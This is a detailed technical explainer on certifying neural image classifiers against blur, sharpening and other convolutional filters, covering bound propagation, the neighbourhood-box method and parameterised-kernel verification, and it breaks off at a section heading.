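# Certifying neural networks against blur and other convolutional filters

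## Filters, norm bounds and robustness certificates

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "the digit 7". A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that the classifier gives the same label to every image in a precisely described set. Early work on certificates used sets in which each pixel may change slightly and independently of the others, as it would under faint noise. An out-of-focus lens, a shaking hand or a sharpening step in the phone's software instead mixes each pixel with its neighbours. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) point out in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* that motion blur alone can markedly degrade a network's performance. A certificate against such a filter proves that applying it to a given image, at any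 strength up to a stated limit, does not change the label.

### Images, kernels and convolution

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, running from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three such grids, one each for red, green and blue, and a filter treats each of them separately with the same weights. Those weights sit in a much smaller grid, the kernel. To compute one pixel of the filtered image, lay the kernel over the original with its centre on that pixel, multiply each weight by the pixel value underneath it, and add up the products. Then slide the kernel along by one pixel and do it again. For an image I and a kernel K the formula is

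(I ∗ K)(i, j) = Σ I(i + k, j + l) · K(k, l)

where the sum runs over all positions (k, l) in the kernel, counted from its centre. In a 3×3 kernel, k and l each take the values −1, 0 and 1. This operation is convolution. Strictly speaking, signal processing turns the kernel through 180 degrees first and has another name, cross-correlation, for the version without the turn. Most of machine learning says "convolution" anyway, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, remark, and the four standard kernels below look the same after half a turn.

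```
Identity       Box blur            Sharpen               Motion blur, 45°

0   0   0      1/9  1/9  1/9         0   −1/4    0          0    0   1/3
0   1   0      1/9  1/9  1/9       −1/4    2   −1/4         0   1/3   0
0   0   0      1/9  1/9  1/9         0   −1/4    0         1/3   0    0
```

The identity kernel copies the image. Box blur replaces each pixel with the unweighted average of the nine pixels in the 3×3 block centred on it. Motion blur at 45° averages three pixels along a diagonal, which is roughly what a sensor records when the camera moves in that direction during the exposure. Sharpening doubles each pixel and subtracts a quarter of each of its four direct neighbours, which exaggerates existing differences between them.

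The weights in all four kernels sum to 1 (for sharpening, 2 − 4 × 1/4) to preserve brightness. In a flat patch where every pixel has the value v, the output is v times the sum of the weights, so a sum of 1 leaves the patch unchanged and a sum of 0.9 would darken it by a tenth. Box blur and motion blur also have no negative weights, so they are averaging filters, and their output always lies between the darkest and brightest pixels under the kernel. Sharpening has negative weights, so its output can fall outside that range.

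At the border of an image, the kernel extends past the edge. One option is to skip every position where it doesn't fit. An image i pixels wide then shrinks to i − k + 1 under a kernel of width k, so a 28×28 image from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, shrinks to 26×26 under a 3×3 filter and to 20×20 under a 9×9 filter. A classifier expects a fixed input size, so software usually adds a frame of extra pixels, called padding, before filtering. For odd k, a frame (k − 1)/2 pixels wide keeps the size the same. The frame is commonly made of zeros, which are black pixels, so it darkens the border. On an all-white image, a 3×3 box blur would reduce the pixels along each side to 2/3, because three of the nine weights land on the frame, and the corner pixels to 4/9. Repeating the outermost pixels outward avoids this artefact.

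Now take an image whose left-hand columns are all dark (0) and whose right-hand columns are all bright (1), padded by repeating the outermost pixels. Call it the edge image. Under 3×3 box blur, a pixel in the last dark column has six dark pixels and three bright ones in its neighbourhood, so it becomes 3/9 = 1/3. A pixel in the first bright column has the opposite mix and becomes 2/3. Everywhere else all nine pixels agree and nothing happens. Since all rows of the image are alike, a single row shows what each filter does:

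| Filter (3×3) | Pixel values across the edge |
|---|---|
| None (identity) | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Box blur | 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1 |
| Motion blur, 45° | 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1 |
| Motion blur, vertical | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Sharpen | 0, 0, −1/4, 5/4, 1, 1 |

Vertical motion blur averages each pixel with the ones above and below it. In the edge image these pixels are equal, so the filter changes nothing, however long the blur. A filter's effect therefore depends on both the image and the kernel, and two different kernels, such as box blur and the diagonal kernel, can produce the same output. In the last row, sharpening overshoots on both sides of the edge, producing values that an ordinary image file cannot store.

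Convolution is also linear, and most methods for certifying blur rely on this. Dumoulin and Visin give a small example in which a 4×4 image is unrolled into a list of 16 numbers, and a 3×3 filter without padding becomes a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns. Each row holds the same nine weights at shifted positions and zeros in the other seven. Convolution is linear in the kernel too. For a fixed image, each output pixel is a weighted sum of the kernel's entries, with pixel values as the coefficients.

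### The verification problem

The neural networks considered here are chains of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each entry of the result, and applies an activation function. This function is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

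Suppose the network correctly assigns an image x̄ to class c, and let S be a set of images that contains x̄. Writing f_c(x) for the score of class c at image x, the verification problem is to prove that

for every x in S, f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j.

Such a proof is local, meaning it covers only one image and the inputs around it. A global version, covering all possible inputs, exists in theory, but *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) reports that the field mostly regards it as computationally intractable. Researchers therefore run the verifier on many test images and give the certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

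Most of the literature takes S to be a norm ball, meaning all images within a set distance ε of the original. The two common balls differ in how they measure distance:

- ℓ∞ ball: |x_i − x̄_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i
- ℓ2 ball: √( Σ (x_i − x̄_i)² ) ≤ ε

The ℓ∞ ball lets every pixel change by up to the radius at the same time, while the ℓ2 ball limits the combined size of the changes. On a 28×28 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 lets one pixel change by 0.1 if the others stay fixed, or all 784 pixels change by 0.1/28, about 0.0036. Verifiers mostly work with the ℓ∞ ball because it is a list of intervals, one per pixel. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* gives an example with the input (1, 2, 3, 4) and ε = 0.5, where the first entry may lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, the second from 1.5 to 2.5, and likewise for the other two. Applying an echo filter with weights (1, 0, 0.5) and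 zero padding to this input gives (1, 2.5, 4, 3). The last two entries change by 1, which is more than ε, so even this quite mild filter produces an output outside the ball.

For images, typical values of ε are 2/255 and 8/255, or two and eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Robustness at these radii is still hard to prove. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists recent networks trained specifically to be certifiable on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. One of them classifies 83.54% of the test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at ε = 2/255. For another network, at ε = 8/255, the corresponding figures are 57.19% and 35.49%.

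Blur needs its own description because it changes pixels jointly. The kernel and the input image determine every output pixel, whereas each pixel in an ℓ∞ ball can vary independently. The changes can also be large. Box blur changes the pixel values in two columns of the edge image by 1/3, more than ten times 8/255, and an ℓ∞ ball large enough to include that change would also contain many images that no blur could produce.

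The natural remedy is to use a set of kernels. In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, Duong, Nguyen and colleagues define the problem as showing that, for a given image X and every kernel K in a set 𝒦, the network's output on X ∗ K has a required property, such as still picking the original class. The difficulty is then choosing 𝒦. If it is too small, the certificate leaves out blurs that real cameras produce, but if it is too large, the proof may fail or turn up a counterexample that doesn't look like any real blur.

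### What a verifier can answer

A verifier takes a network and a set of inputs and returns one of three answers. "Verified" means the property holds over the whole set. "Unsafe" comes with a counterexample, an input in the set that the network gets wrong. "Undecided" means the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample. Many papers instead use the vocabulary of logic solvers, where the question is whether some input satisfies the description of a failure. UNSAT (no such input exists) therefore means "verified", and SAT means "unsafe".

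A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" for a set that contains a counterexample. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Complete methods often encode the network exactly, as a mixed-integer optimisation problem or a logical formula, and in the worst case they enumerate an enormous number of cases. Incomplete methods replace the network's behaviour with a simpler over-approximation that contains it. If the over-approximation has no errors, neither does the network. If it has errors, they may come from the approximation rather than the network, so the verifier returns "undecided".

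A failed search for a counterexample is evidence that a network is robust, but not proof. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A standard gradient-based attack on a small network searched an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.1 around an image of a handwritten 8, taking 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points. The network still classified the worst image the attack found as an "eight". An exhaustive search of the same ball then found an image that the network classified as a "two".

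A program that implements a sound algorithm can still be unsound. Most verification theory assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. The annual verification contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Over the 3,373 problems of the main track in 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the verifier NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and 58 from another tool, nnenum. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. Rounding can also make it unclear which answer is right. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the input constraints by a tiny tolerance, so a proof and a "counterexample" for the same problem could both count as correct. The 2026 rules ended that, though Ladner and colleagues concede that results extremely close to the boundary may still depend on how the software evaluates the network.

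### Bound propagation

Most fast verifiers rest on bound propagation: start from limits on the inputs and compute, layer by layer, limits on everything the network calculates from them. A network with two pixels and two ReLU units is enough to show how it works. Let both pixels be 0.5 in the original image, and let the units be

u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
u₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose the correct class's score exceeds the only other class's score by the margin m = 0.35 − u₁ − u₂. At the original image both units are 0, so the margin is 0.35. The classification is robust if m stays positive over the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.1, where each pixel may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

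The simplest scheme is interval bound propagation. Gowal and colleagues describe each box of values by its centre μ and its radius r. A linear step Wx + b gives a new centre Wμ + b and a new radius |W|r, where |W| is the entrywise absolute value of the weight matrix. In the example, both sums inside the ReLUs have centre 0 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so both lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of each interval shows that u₁ and u₂ lie between 0 and 0.2. The margin is then at least 0.35 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.05, and because this bound is negative, the verifier returns "undecided".

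Yet the network is robust. When both units are active, x₂ cancels and their sum is 2x₁ − 1, which never exceeds 0.2. When only one is active, it is at most 0.2. The true worst-case margin is therefore 0.15. Interval arithmetic does not show this because it bounds each unit separately, without accounting for their dependence on the same pixels. For the same reason, bounding each class score separately would loosen the result further, so Gowal and colleagues bound the difference between two scores directly, as the margin m does here. In return for its looser bounds, the method needs only about as much computation as running the network twice.

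Linear bound propagation keeps some of the lost information. Instead of a number, each unit gets a straight line above it and another below it, as functions of the inputs. For an input s between −0.2 and 0.2, the line (s + 0.2)/2 lies on or above ReLU(s) throughout. Add the two upper lines together and x₂ cancels again:

u₁ + u₂ ≤ (2x₁ − 1 + 0.4)/2 = x₁ − 0.3 ≤ 0.3

The margin is now at least 0.05. This bound is looser than the true value of 0.15, but it is positive, so a single pass verifies the property. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in the 2026 contest work on this principle and run on graphics processors. The winner also adjusts the lines by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds.

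### Splitting the problem

In deeper networks the slack accumulates from layer to layer, and a single pass often fails to decide the property. The standard response is branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases, bounds each one separately, and keeps dividing those that remain undecided. This can make bound propagation, an incomplete method, complete.

Input splitting divides the set of inputs and bounds each part separately. In the two-pixel example with plain intervals, the range of x₂ can be cut at 0.5. In the lower half, u₁ can still reach 0.2 but u₂ can reach only 0.1, so the margin is at least 0.05. In the upper half, the limits on u₁ and u₂ are swapped and the margin bound is the same. Two interval passes, which take little compute, are therefore enough to certify the example, while a single pass is not. The choice of cut matters. If the verifier had cut x₁ first, the margin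 bound for the half from 0.5 to 0.6 would have stayed at −0.05, and that half would have needed another cut.

Neuron splitting divides the problem by the behaviour of a unit inside the network instead of by the inputs. A ReLU is flat at 0 for negative inputs and rises linearly for positive ones, so it needs no approximation within either piece. In this example, two units give four cases, and the split recovers the exact answer. In three of the cases at least one unit is 0, and the margin is at least 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15. In the fourth both are active, and the margin is 0.35 − (2x₁ − 1), which is also at least 0.15.

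The 2026 contest gives a rough idea of how much these more elaborate methods help. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems. Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately simple baseline called SuperSimple, which runs a gradient attack, then tries linear bounds without any splitting, and stops if neither gives an answer. It solved 1,551. SuperSimple found nearly as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,182) but far fewer proofs (544 against 1,982). Not all of that gap comes from splitting, since SuperSimple returned results on fewer of the benchmarks. On six networks trained for certification, however, α,β-CROWN still timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 ℓ∞ problems with 1,000 seconds allowed for each, and on one of the six it timed out on 14% of them.

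Whether it is better to split inputs or neurons depends mainly on how many numbers describe the input set. Halving the range of every pixel in a 28×28 image just once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, so verifiers usually split neurons for norm balls on images. A set controlled by a single number can be divided into just a hundred pieces, each a hundredth as wide as the original. Brückner and Lomuscio describe input splitting as particularly effective for such low-dimensional sets. PyRAT, which came third in the contest, likewise can split the inputs on small networks and problems, and it splits ReLU units on larger networks.

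## Bounding every averaging filter by the neighbourhood minimum and maximum

A classifier can be certified against filters without choosing a kernel. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed (2022), in *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks*, compute an interval for each pixel of the filtered image that holds for every averaging filter of a given size. Verifiers built for ℓ∞ balls already accept such intervals, so the method needs no new verification algorithm. Part of the motivation was fog and snow, which affect some parts of an image more than others. In principle, a separate kernel at every pixel could imitate such a disturbance. The intervals cover all those kernels, which nobody could list in advance.

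### Building the box

For a filter of size k×k, the procedure is:

1. Centre a k×k window on a pixel and ignore any part of the window that falls outside the image.
2. Record the smallest and the largest pixel value in the window.
3. Do the same for every pixel. The smallest values form one image, L, and the largest form another, U.
4. Ask a verifier whether the network keeps its answer for every image x with L(i, j) ≤ x(i, j) ≤ U(i, j) at all pixels.

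The set in step 4 is the neighbourhood box. Suppose the window around some pixel contains these values:

```
0.1  0.2  0.7
0.1  0.3  0.8
0.2  0.4  0.9
```

The centre pixel, originally 0.3, gets the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. Box blur would change it to 3.7/9, about 0.41, and motion blur at 45° to (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4. Both values are well inside the interval. In a colour image, each channel gets its own intervals.

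For a white digit on a black background, L shows the digit with thinner strokes and U shows it with thicker ones. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) had already used both kinds of image in verification. It treats the average, median, minimum and maximum over a square window as four separate image transformations. Window sizes are whole numbers no larger than the image, so a program can try every possible output of each transformation. For a given window, the neighbourhood box contains all four outputs and every other image between the minimum and the maximum.

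Mziou-Sallami and Adjed passed their boxes to DeepPoly, a sound but incomplete verifier that uses linear bound propagation. DeepPoly can therefore fail to prove that a network is robust even when it is.

### Why the box contains every averaging filter

Take one output pixel. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the values in its window, with smallest value m and largest value M, and let w₁, …, wₙ be the kernel's weights. The filtered value is y = Σ wₜxₜ. No weight is negative, so replacing every xₜ with m cannot raise the sum, and replacing every xₜ with M cannot lower it:

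m · Σ wₜ ≤ y ≤ M · Σ wₜ

The weights sum to 1, so m ≤ y ≤ M. The same argument works at every pixel, so the whole filtered image lies inside the box.

No tighter limits on a single pixel would hold for every averaging filter. Brückner and Lomuscio point out that a kernel with a 1 at the position of the smallest value and 0 everywhere else produces exactly m. Putting the 1 at the position of the largest value produces M.

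A 3×3 kernel with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere shifts the image by at most one pixel in each direction. There are nine such kernels, and Duong and colleagues use the fact that convolution with any 3×3 kernel is a weighted sum of convolutions with these nine. The output of a 3×3 averaging filter is therefore a weighted average of nine shifted copies of the image. The neighbourhood box is the smallest box that contains all nine copies.

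The box also contains many images that no single kernel can produce, because the proof treats each pixel separately and ignores that the weights are the same everywhere. If the kernel may change from pixel to pixel, the box is exact. A kernel can produce any value between the neighbourhood minimum m and maximum M by putting one weight on the darkest pixel and the rest on the brightest. A proof over the box would therefore cover a lens that blurs the background but not the foreground, or a camera that rotates during the exposure and smears the corners more than the centre, as long as the blur at each point fits inside the window. It would also cover a median filter, which no single kernel can express.

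The boxes are also nested. A 3×3 kernel is a 5×5 kernel whose outer entries are zero, so a proof for all 5×5 filters also covers all 3×3 filters. Any misclassified image in the 3×3 box also lies in every larger box.

### Which filters fall outside

The certificate covers kernels whose weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, as Duong and colleagues state. Brückner and Lomuscio describe it as covering any kernel whose values lie between 0 and 1, but that condition is too weak. A 3×3 kernel of nine ones satisfies it and turns a flat grey patch of value 0.5 into a patch of value 4.5. A kernel of nine zeros also satisfies it and turns the patch black. The box allows only the value 0.5 for this patch, since every pixel in the window has that value.

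No weaker condition guarantees these bounds for every image. The weights must sum to 1 to keep the output within the bounds on every flat patch, as these two kernels show. They must also be nonnegative. If an image is black except for one white pixel and a negative weight lands on that pixel, the output is negative, while the smallest value in the window is 0.

Sharpening fails for this reason. On the edge image, it overshoots the box's range of 0 to 1 in both columns next to the edge. Some sharpened pixels do land inside their intervals, such as the centre pixel of the 3×3 window above, which becomes 2 × 0.3 − (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.4)/4 = 0.225. But a certificate covers the sharpened image only if every pixel lies inside its interval, and strong edges usually prevent that.

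Padding can also push an averaging filter's output outside the box. Zero padding, for example, makes box blur darken the border of an all-white image. But the procedure ignores positions outside the image, so every window contains only white pixels and the box contains only the all-white image. This matters for photographs but hardly for MNIST, where the background is black and zero padding adds no new values near the border. Including 0 among the values wherever a window overlaps the padding fixes the problem. Padding by repeating the outermost pixels needs no fix, because every repeated value already belongs to a pixel in the window.

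### What one kernel can do to an edge

The edge image, dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, shows how loose the box is when the same kernel applies everywhere. In any 3×3 averaging filter, the weights in the kernel's right-hand column have some sum a, and those in its left-hand column have some sum c. A pixel in the last dark column takes the value a, because only the right-hand weights fall on bright pixels. A pixel in the first bright column takes the value 1 − c, because only the left-hand weights fall on dark pixels. This holds in every row, and no other pixels change.

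Any 3×3 averaging filter can therefore change the edge image only by giving the left of two neighbouring columns the constant value a and the right one the constant value 1 − c. Box blur and diagonal motion blur both have a = c = 1/3, and vertical motion blur has a = c = 0. Since a + c is at most 1, the left column never becomes brighter than the right one.

In the neighbourhood box, every pixel in those two columns may take any value from 0 to 1, independently of the rest. The four rows on the right below belong to the box as much as the blurred edge on the left does:

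```
Box blur               Also in the box
0   1/3   2/3   1      0   1   0   1
0   1/3   2/3   1      0   0   1   1
0   1/3   2/3   1      0   1   1   1
0   1/3   2/3   1      0   0   0   1
```

If the image has 28 rows, the two columns contain 56 pixels, and the box includes all 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) ways of filling them with 0s and 1s. A single averaging filter can produce only three of these patterns: the original edge and the edge shifted one column left or right. Larger windows make the mismatch worse. With a 9×9 window, the box lets eight columns, or 224 pixels, vary freely, but their values under a 9×9 averaging filter depend on only eight numbers, which describe how the filter's total weight is divided among its nine columns.

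For a white digit on a black background, the lower limit is 0 wherever the window includes some background. If every stroke is less than k pixels wide, every window includes some background, so L is completely black. No averaging filter could do this to a digit that sits clear of the border, because such a filter redistributes brightness without changing the total. But the box still contains the blank image, so a certificate for a handwritten 7 would have to prove that the network classifies a blank image as a 7. The box around a handwritten 1 contains the same blank image, and the network can give it only one label. At such a filter size, the method can therefore certify images of at most one of the ten digits, regardless of the network or verifier.

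Photographs have fewer hard edges, so their intervals are often narrower. But colour adds some freedom to the box, because a filter applies the same weights to red, green and blue, whereas a pixel in the box can combine its darkest red with its brightest blue. For a 32×32 colour image from CIFAR-10, the box can have up to 3,072 independent dimensions, compared with eight for the weights of a 3×3 averaging filter.

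### The 2022 experiment

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed tested the method on 50 images from MNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10. For MNIST, they used four fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer, and one convolutional network. These networks had between 110 and 13,798 units. For CIFAR-10, they used three fully connected networks and a convolutional one with 53,938 units. They reported the share of correctly classified images for which DeepPoly proved robustness. Certified accuracy divides by all test images instead, so it tends to be lower.

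The highest score was 30%, or at most 15 digits, which the convolutional MNIST network reached with 3×3 filters. Brückner and Lomuscio report that the lowest score at that filter size was 0%.

The paper gives inconsistent filter sizes. Its description of the experiment gives a range from 2×2 to 18×18 for settings 1 to 9, but its discussion of the results equates setting 1 with a 3×3 filter. The printed algorithm matches the discussion because its window extends the same number of pixels in each direction, which would make the range 3×3 to 19×19. The difference is small, but it makes any statement about a particular size slightly uncertain.

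Convolutional networks scored higher than fully connected ones, especially for filters up to 13×13. Among the fully connected networks, scores fell as the number of layers and units grew, and Mziou-Sallami and Adjed infer that complexity improves accuracy but often harms robustness. The experiment can't really support that inference, because DeepPoly's approximation errors build up from layer to layer, so a deep network can score worse than a shallow one even if it is just as robust. An exact verifier or a search for counterexamples would have shown whether the lower scores came from weaker robustness or from these errors.

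The smallest MNIST network, with 110 units, kept its score at filter sizes where the others declined. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed suggest that it never learned the details of the images, so losing them did not affect it. That may be right, but it is a poor sort of robustness. At 13×13 the window is wider than any normal pen stroke in a 28×28 image, so the blank-image argument applies and the proofs can cover only one digit. A network that classifies a blank image and most images resembling it as "1" could have its 1s certified at almost any filter size.

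Scores were higher overall on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The paper attributes this to CIFAR-10's slightly larger images and richer texture, which leaves more information after filtering. The boxes may also have been smaller for CIFAR-10, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar and produce shorter intervals, while the intervals next to the stroke of a digit run all the way from black to white.

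*Integrative System of Deep Classifiers Certification* (Smati, Khalsi and Sallami, 2022) extended the interval bounds from images to two-dimensional outlines of shapes, using the MPEG7 database. It reported that combining the two kinds of data was useful for certification. The intervals for images use the same idea as before.

### The 2025 re-run

Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented the neighbourhood box as a baseline for their own method, which describes specific filters with parameterised kernels. They gave the boxes to Venus, a verifier that can split cases and search for counterexamples. Because the boxes have so many dimensions, they had Venus split neurons instead of inputs. The networks were larger than most of those in the 2022 experiment. All but one came from three sets used in the verification competition. The other was a ResNet18, a standard image network with 11.7 million parameters,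 which they trained on CIFAR-10. The table totals the results for filter sizes 3, 5, 7 and 9.

| Benchmark | Networks | Queries | Verified | Unsafe | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist_fc | Three fully connected networks, MNIST | 180 | 0 | 178 | 2 |
| oval21 | Three convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| sri_resnet_a | One residual network trained on attack images, CIFAR-10 | 288 | 0 | 286 | 2 |
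| resnet18 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

Venus verified none of the 788 queries. It found counterexamples for 784 and timed out on the other four. Three of those four must also be unsafe, because the boxes are nested and a counterexample in a smaller box also lies in the larger ones. On mnist_fc, Venus found a counterexample for every image at size 3, so the two timeouts at sizes 7 and 9 are unsafe. On sri_resnet_a, all 72 queries are unsafe at size 5, so the timeout at size 7 is too. Only the timeout at size 3 is unresolved.

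This does not contradict the 30% from 2022, since the networks were different and DeepPoly's proofs are sound. DeepPoly's failures could have come from loose approximations inside the network, and a better verifier might have proved some of those cases. An "unsafe" result is different because each counterexample is an actual image in the box that the network misclassifies, which makes the statement the verifier was trying to prove false. More computing time, tighter bounds or finer splitting cannot change that, so a successful proof for these networks and images requires a smaller set of inputs.

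The counterexamples also don't show that the networks are fragile under blur. For 44 of the 45 MNIST images, Venus proved in a separate run that 3×3 box blur of any strength leaves the label unchanged, yet it found a misclassified image in the 3×3 neighbourhood box of each of the 45, so at least 44 of those counterexamples are not box blurs of the original. They might still come from some other 3×3 averaging filter, which is easy to check. Because convolution is linear in the kernel, such a filter exists for a given counterexample exactly when a set of linear equations has a solution in nine non-negative unknowns that sum to 1. If there is no solution, no 3×3 averaging filter produces that counterexample, but another misclassified image in the neighbourhood box might still be a blur of the original.

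Brückner and Lomuscio mention a drawback of the method's generality, which is that such counterexamples are hard to interpret. This is a serious problem for someone testing a camera system. If the network misclassifies an image with motion blur at 45°, the tester can try a shorter exposure or more training images with that blur, but a misclassified image with arbitrary black and white pixels along its edges gives little indication of what to fix.

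*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* reports a second comparison in which the interval method also proved none of the queries. The comparison covered audio and heart recordings as well as images, and it extended the method to kernels with negative weights to include high-pass filters. Over 3,564 queries, the extended method produced 3,546 counterexamples and 18 timeouts, even though some queries limited the filter to a tenth of its full strength. The paper calls these counterexamples spurious because they violate the constraints that a real filter satisfies.

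This is weaker evidence against the neighbourhood box than the 2025 re-run is. The extended method lets the weights range between a negative and a positive limit and drops the requirement that they sum to 1, so even a flat grey patch, which the original box would leave unchanged, gets an interval that reaches below zero. The paper concedes that its intervals may not be the tightest possible, which could make the comparison less fair.

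## Verifying one known filter at every strength

Someone who tests a camera system often knows which filter to worry about, for example a horizontal smear nine pixels long. The set of inputs can then be far smaller than the neighbourhood box. Brückner and Lomuscio fix one filter and vary only its strength z, from 0 to a chosen limit, so their set has one dimension. They then use a verifier to check whether the label stays the same over that whole range.

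### Kernels with variable entries

The method starts from a kernel whose entries are formulas instead of fixed numbers. Brückner and Lomuscio call a kernel linearly parameterised if it has the form

K = Σ Aᵢzᵢ + B

where z₁, …, zₘ are variables and A₁, …, Aₘ and B are fixed grids of numbers, each the same size as K. Convolving an image I with such a kernel gives

I ∗ K = Σ (I ∗ Aᵢ) zᵢ + I ∗ B

To prove this, take one output pixel p. By definition its value is the sum, over all kernel positions q, of the image value I(p + q) times the weight K(q). Inserting the formula for K(q) and multiplying out gives

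Σ_q I(p + q) · (Σᵢ Aᵢ(q) zᵢ + B(q)) = Σᵢ zᵢ · Σ_q I(p + q) Aᵢ(q) + Σ_q I(p + q) B(q)

Each zᵢ can move outside the sum over q because it has the same value at every kernel position. The inner sums on the right are the convolutions of the image with Aᵢ and with B, which completes the proof. A program can therefore run m + 1 ordinary convolutions with constant kernels and attach the variables afterwards, instead of convolving the image with symbols.

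A single variable is enough to control the strength of one filter. The kernel should be the identity at z = 0 and the target filter at z = 1, and each entry should follow a straight line az + b between those two values. The 3×3 motion blur at 45° has three kinds of entry:

- The centre goes from 1 to 1/3, so it is 1 − 2z/3.
- The two other entries on the diagonal go from 0 to 1/3, so they are z/3.
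- The remaining six entries are 0 throughout.

Collecting the parts with and without z gives A and B:

```
       A                    B               K at z = 1/2

  0     0    1/3        0   0   0          0     0    1/6
  0   −2/3    0         0   1   0          0    2/3    0
 1/3    0     0         0   0   0         1/6    0     0
```

B is the identity kernel, and A is the target minus the identity. The entries of A sum to 0 and those of B sum to 1, so the kernel sums to 1 and preserves brightness at every strength. The same holds for any target whose weights sum to 1.

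Larger kernels work the same way. For motion blur of size s, the central entry is 1 − (1 − 1/s)z and every other entry on the line is z/s. For box blur, the centre is 1 − (1 − 1/s²)z and every other entry is z/s². Sharpening has a centre of 1 + z and spreads a total weight of −z evenly over a diamond of neighbours, four of them at size 3 and 40 at size 9. Sizes must be odd because an even-sized kernel has no central entry for the identity kernel's 1.

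### The perturbation layer

Since B is the identity, I ∗ B is just the original image x̄. Writing y for the fully filtered image, I ∗ A is the difference y − x̄, and the image at strength z is

x(z) = x̄ + z(y − x̄)

This is the straight line from the original image to the filtered one. On the edge image, a 3×3 box blur of strength z turns every row into

0, 0, z/3, 1 − z/3, 1, 1

The diagonal motion blur gives the same result. If the image has 28 rows, 56 pixels change, but z alone determines their values. At z = 0.3, for example, the last dark column is 0.1 and the first bright column is 0.9 in every row. The set of blurred images is a line segment, and it contains none of the patterns with stray black and white pixels that fill the neighbourhood box.

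A verifier takes a network and a range for each of the network's inputs, so the line has to be expressed in that form. Brückner and Lomuscio put a linear layer in front of the network, with y − x̄ flattened into a column of weights and x̄ flattened into a list of constants. This perturbation layer takes z as its only input and outputs the filtered image, which goes into the original network. The verifier must then prove that the original class keeps the highest score for every z between 0 and the limit. Earlier work had used extra layers like this for changes such as brightness and contrast.

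The layer's weights now include the image, so every combination of image and filter needs a new layer, which takes two convolutions to build. This layer and the network's first linear step combine into a single linear step, so the input to each unit in the first hidden layer is an exact linear function of z. Approximation errors can therefore begin only at the first ReLU.

### Why splitting one variable works so well

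A small example shows what the verifier gains. Let a = z/3 and b = 1 − z/3 be the pixels on the dark and bright sides of the edge, and let a network compute

u₁ = ReLU(b − a − 0.5)
u₂ = ReLU(0.5 − (b − a))

with the margin m = 0.6 − u₁ − u₂. As z goes from 0 to 1, the contrast b − a falls from 1 to 1/3. Interval arithmetic therefore limits u₁ to 1/2 and u₂ to 1/6, and the margin is at least 0.6 − 1/2 − 1/6, about −0.07. The verifier can't decide the question from this bound.

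The two worst cases never occur together, though, because u₁ is largest for the sharp image and u₂ for the fully blurred one. Splitting the range at z = 1/2 separates them. In the lower half the contrast is at least 2/3, so u₂ is 0 and the margin is at least 0.1. In the upper half both units are at most 1/6, and the margin is at least 0.26. One pass over each half therefore certifies the network at every strength. Over the neighbourhood box the same network is unsafe, since a = 1 and b = 0 gives a margin of −0.9.

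Networks with thousands of units behave similarly. Along a line of images, each class score of a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of the filter's strength, with breakpoints only where a unit switches on or off. Linear bounds are exact on any stretch of the line where no unit switches, and a short enough stretch contains few switches. Cutting every stretch in half only doubles the computation, regardless of the number of pixels.

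*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* compared splitting the input with splitting neurons, using the verifier α,β-CROWN and a one-variable layer of the same kind. On problems with an echo filter, α,β-CROWN solved 90% when it split the input and 20% when it split neurons. The gap was smaller for motion blur on images, where input splitting solved 77% to 81%, depending on the angle, and neuron splitting solved 65% to 70%.

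Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with one variable in *veriFIRE*, an industrial project on an airborne wildfire detector from Elbit Systems. They wanted to prove that the detector's confidence never drops below its starting value when a fire gets brighter. A linear layer with one input, the brightness, added the fire to a background image, and the verifiers solved every query in under five minutes. A second property had four inputs, two for the fire's position and one each for blur and brightness, and was much harder to verify. The extra variables may not be the only reason. The blur function was nonlinear, so the researchers had to approximate it with another neural network in front of the detector, which gave the verifier more ReLUs to handle.

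### Results on image classifiers

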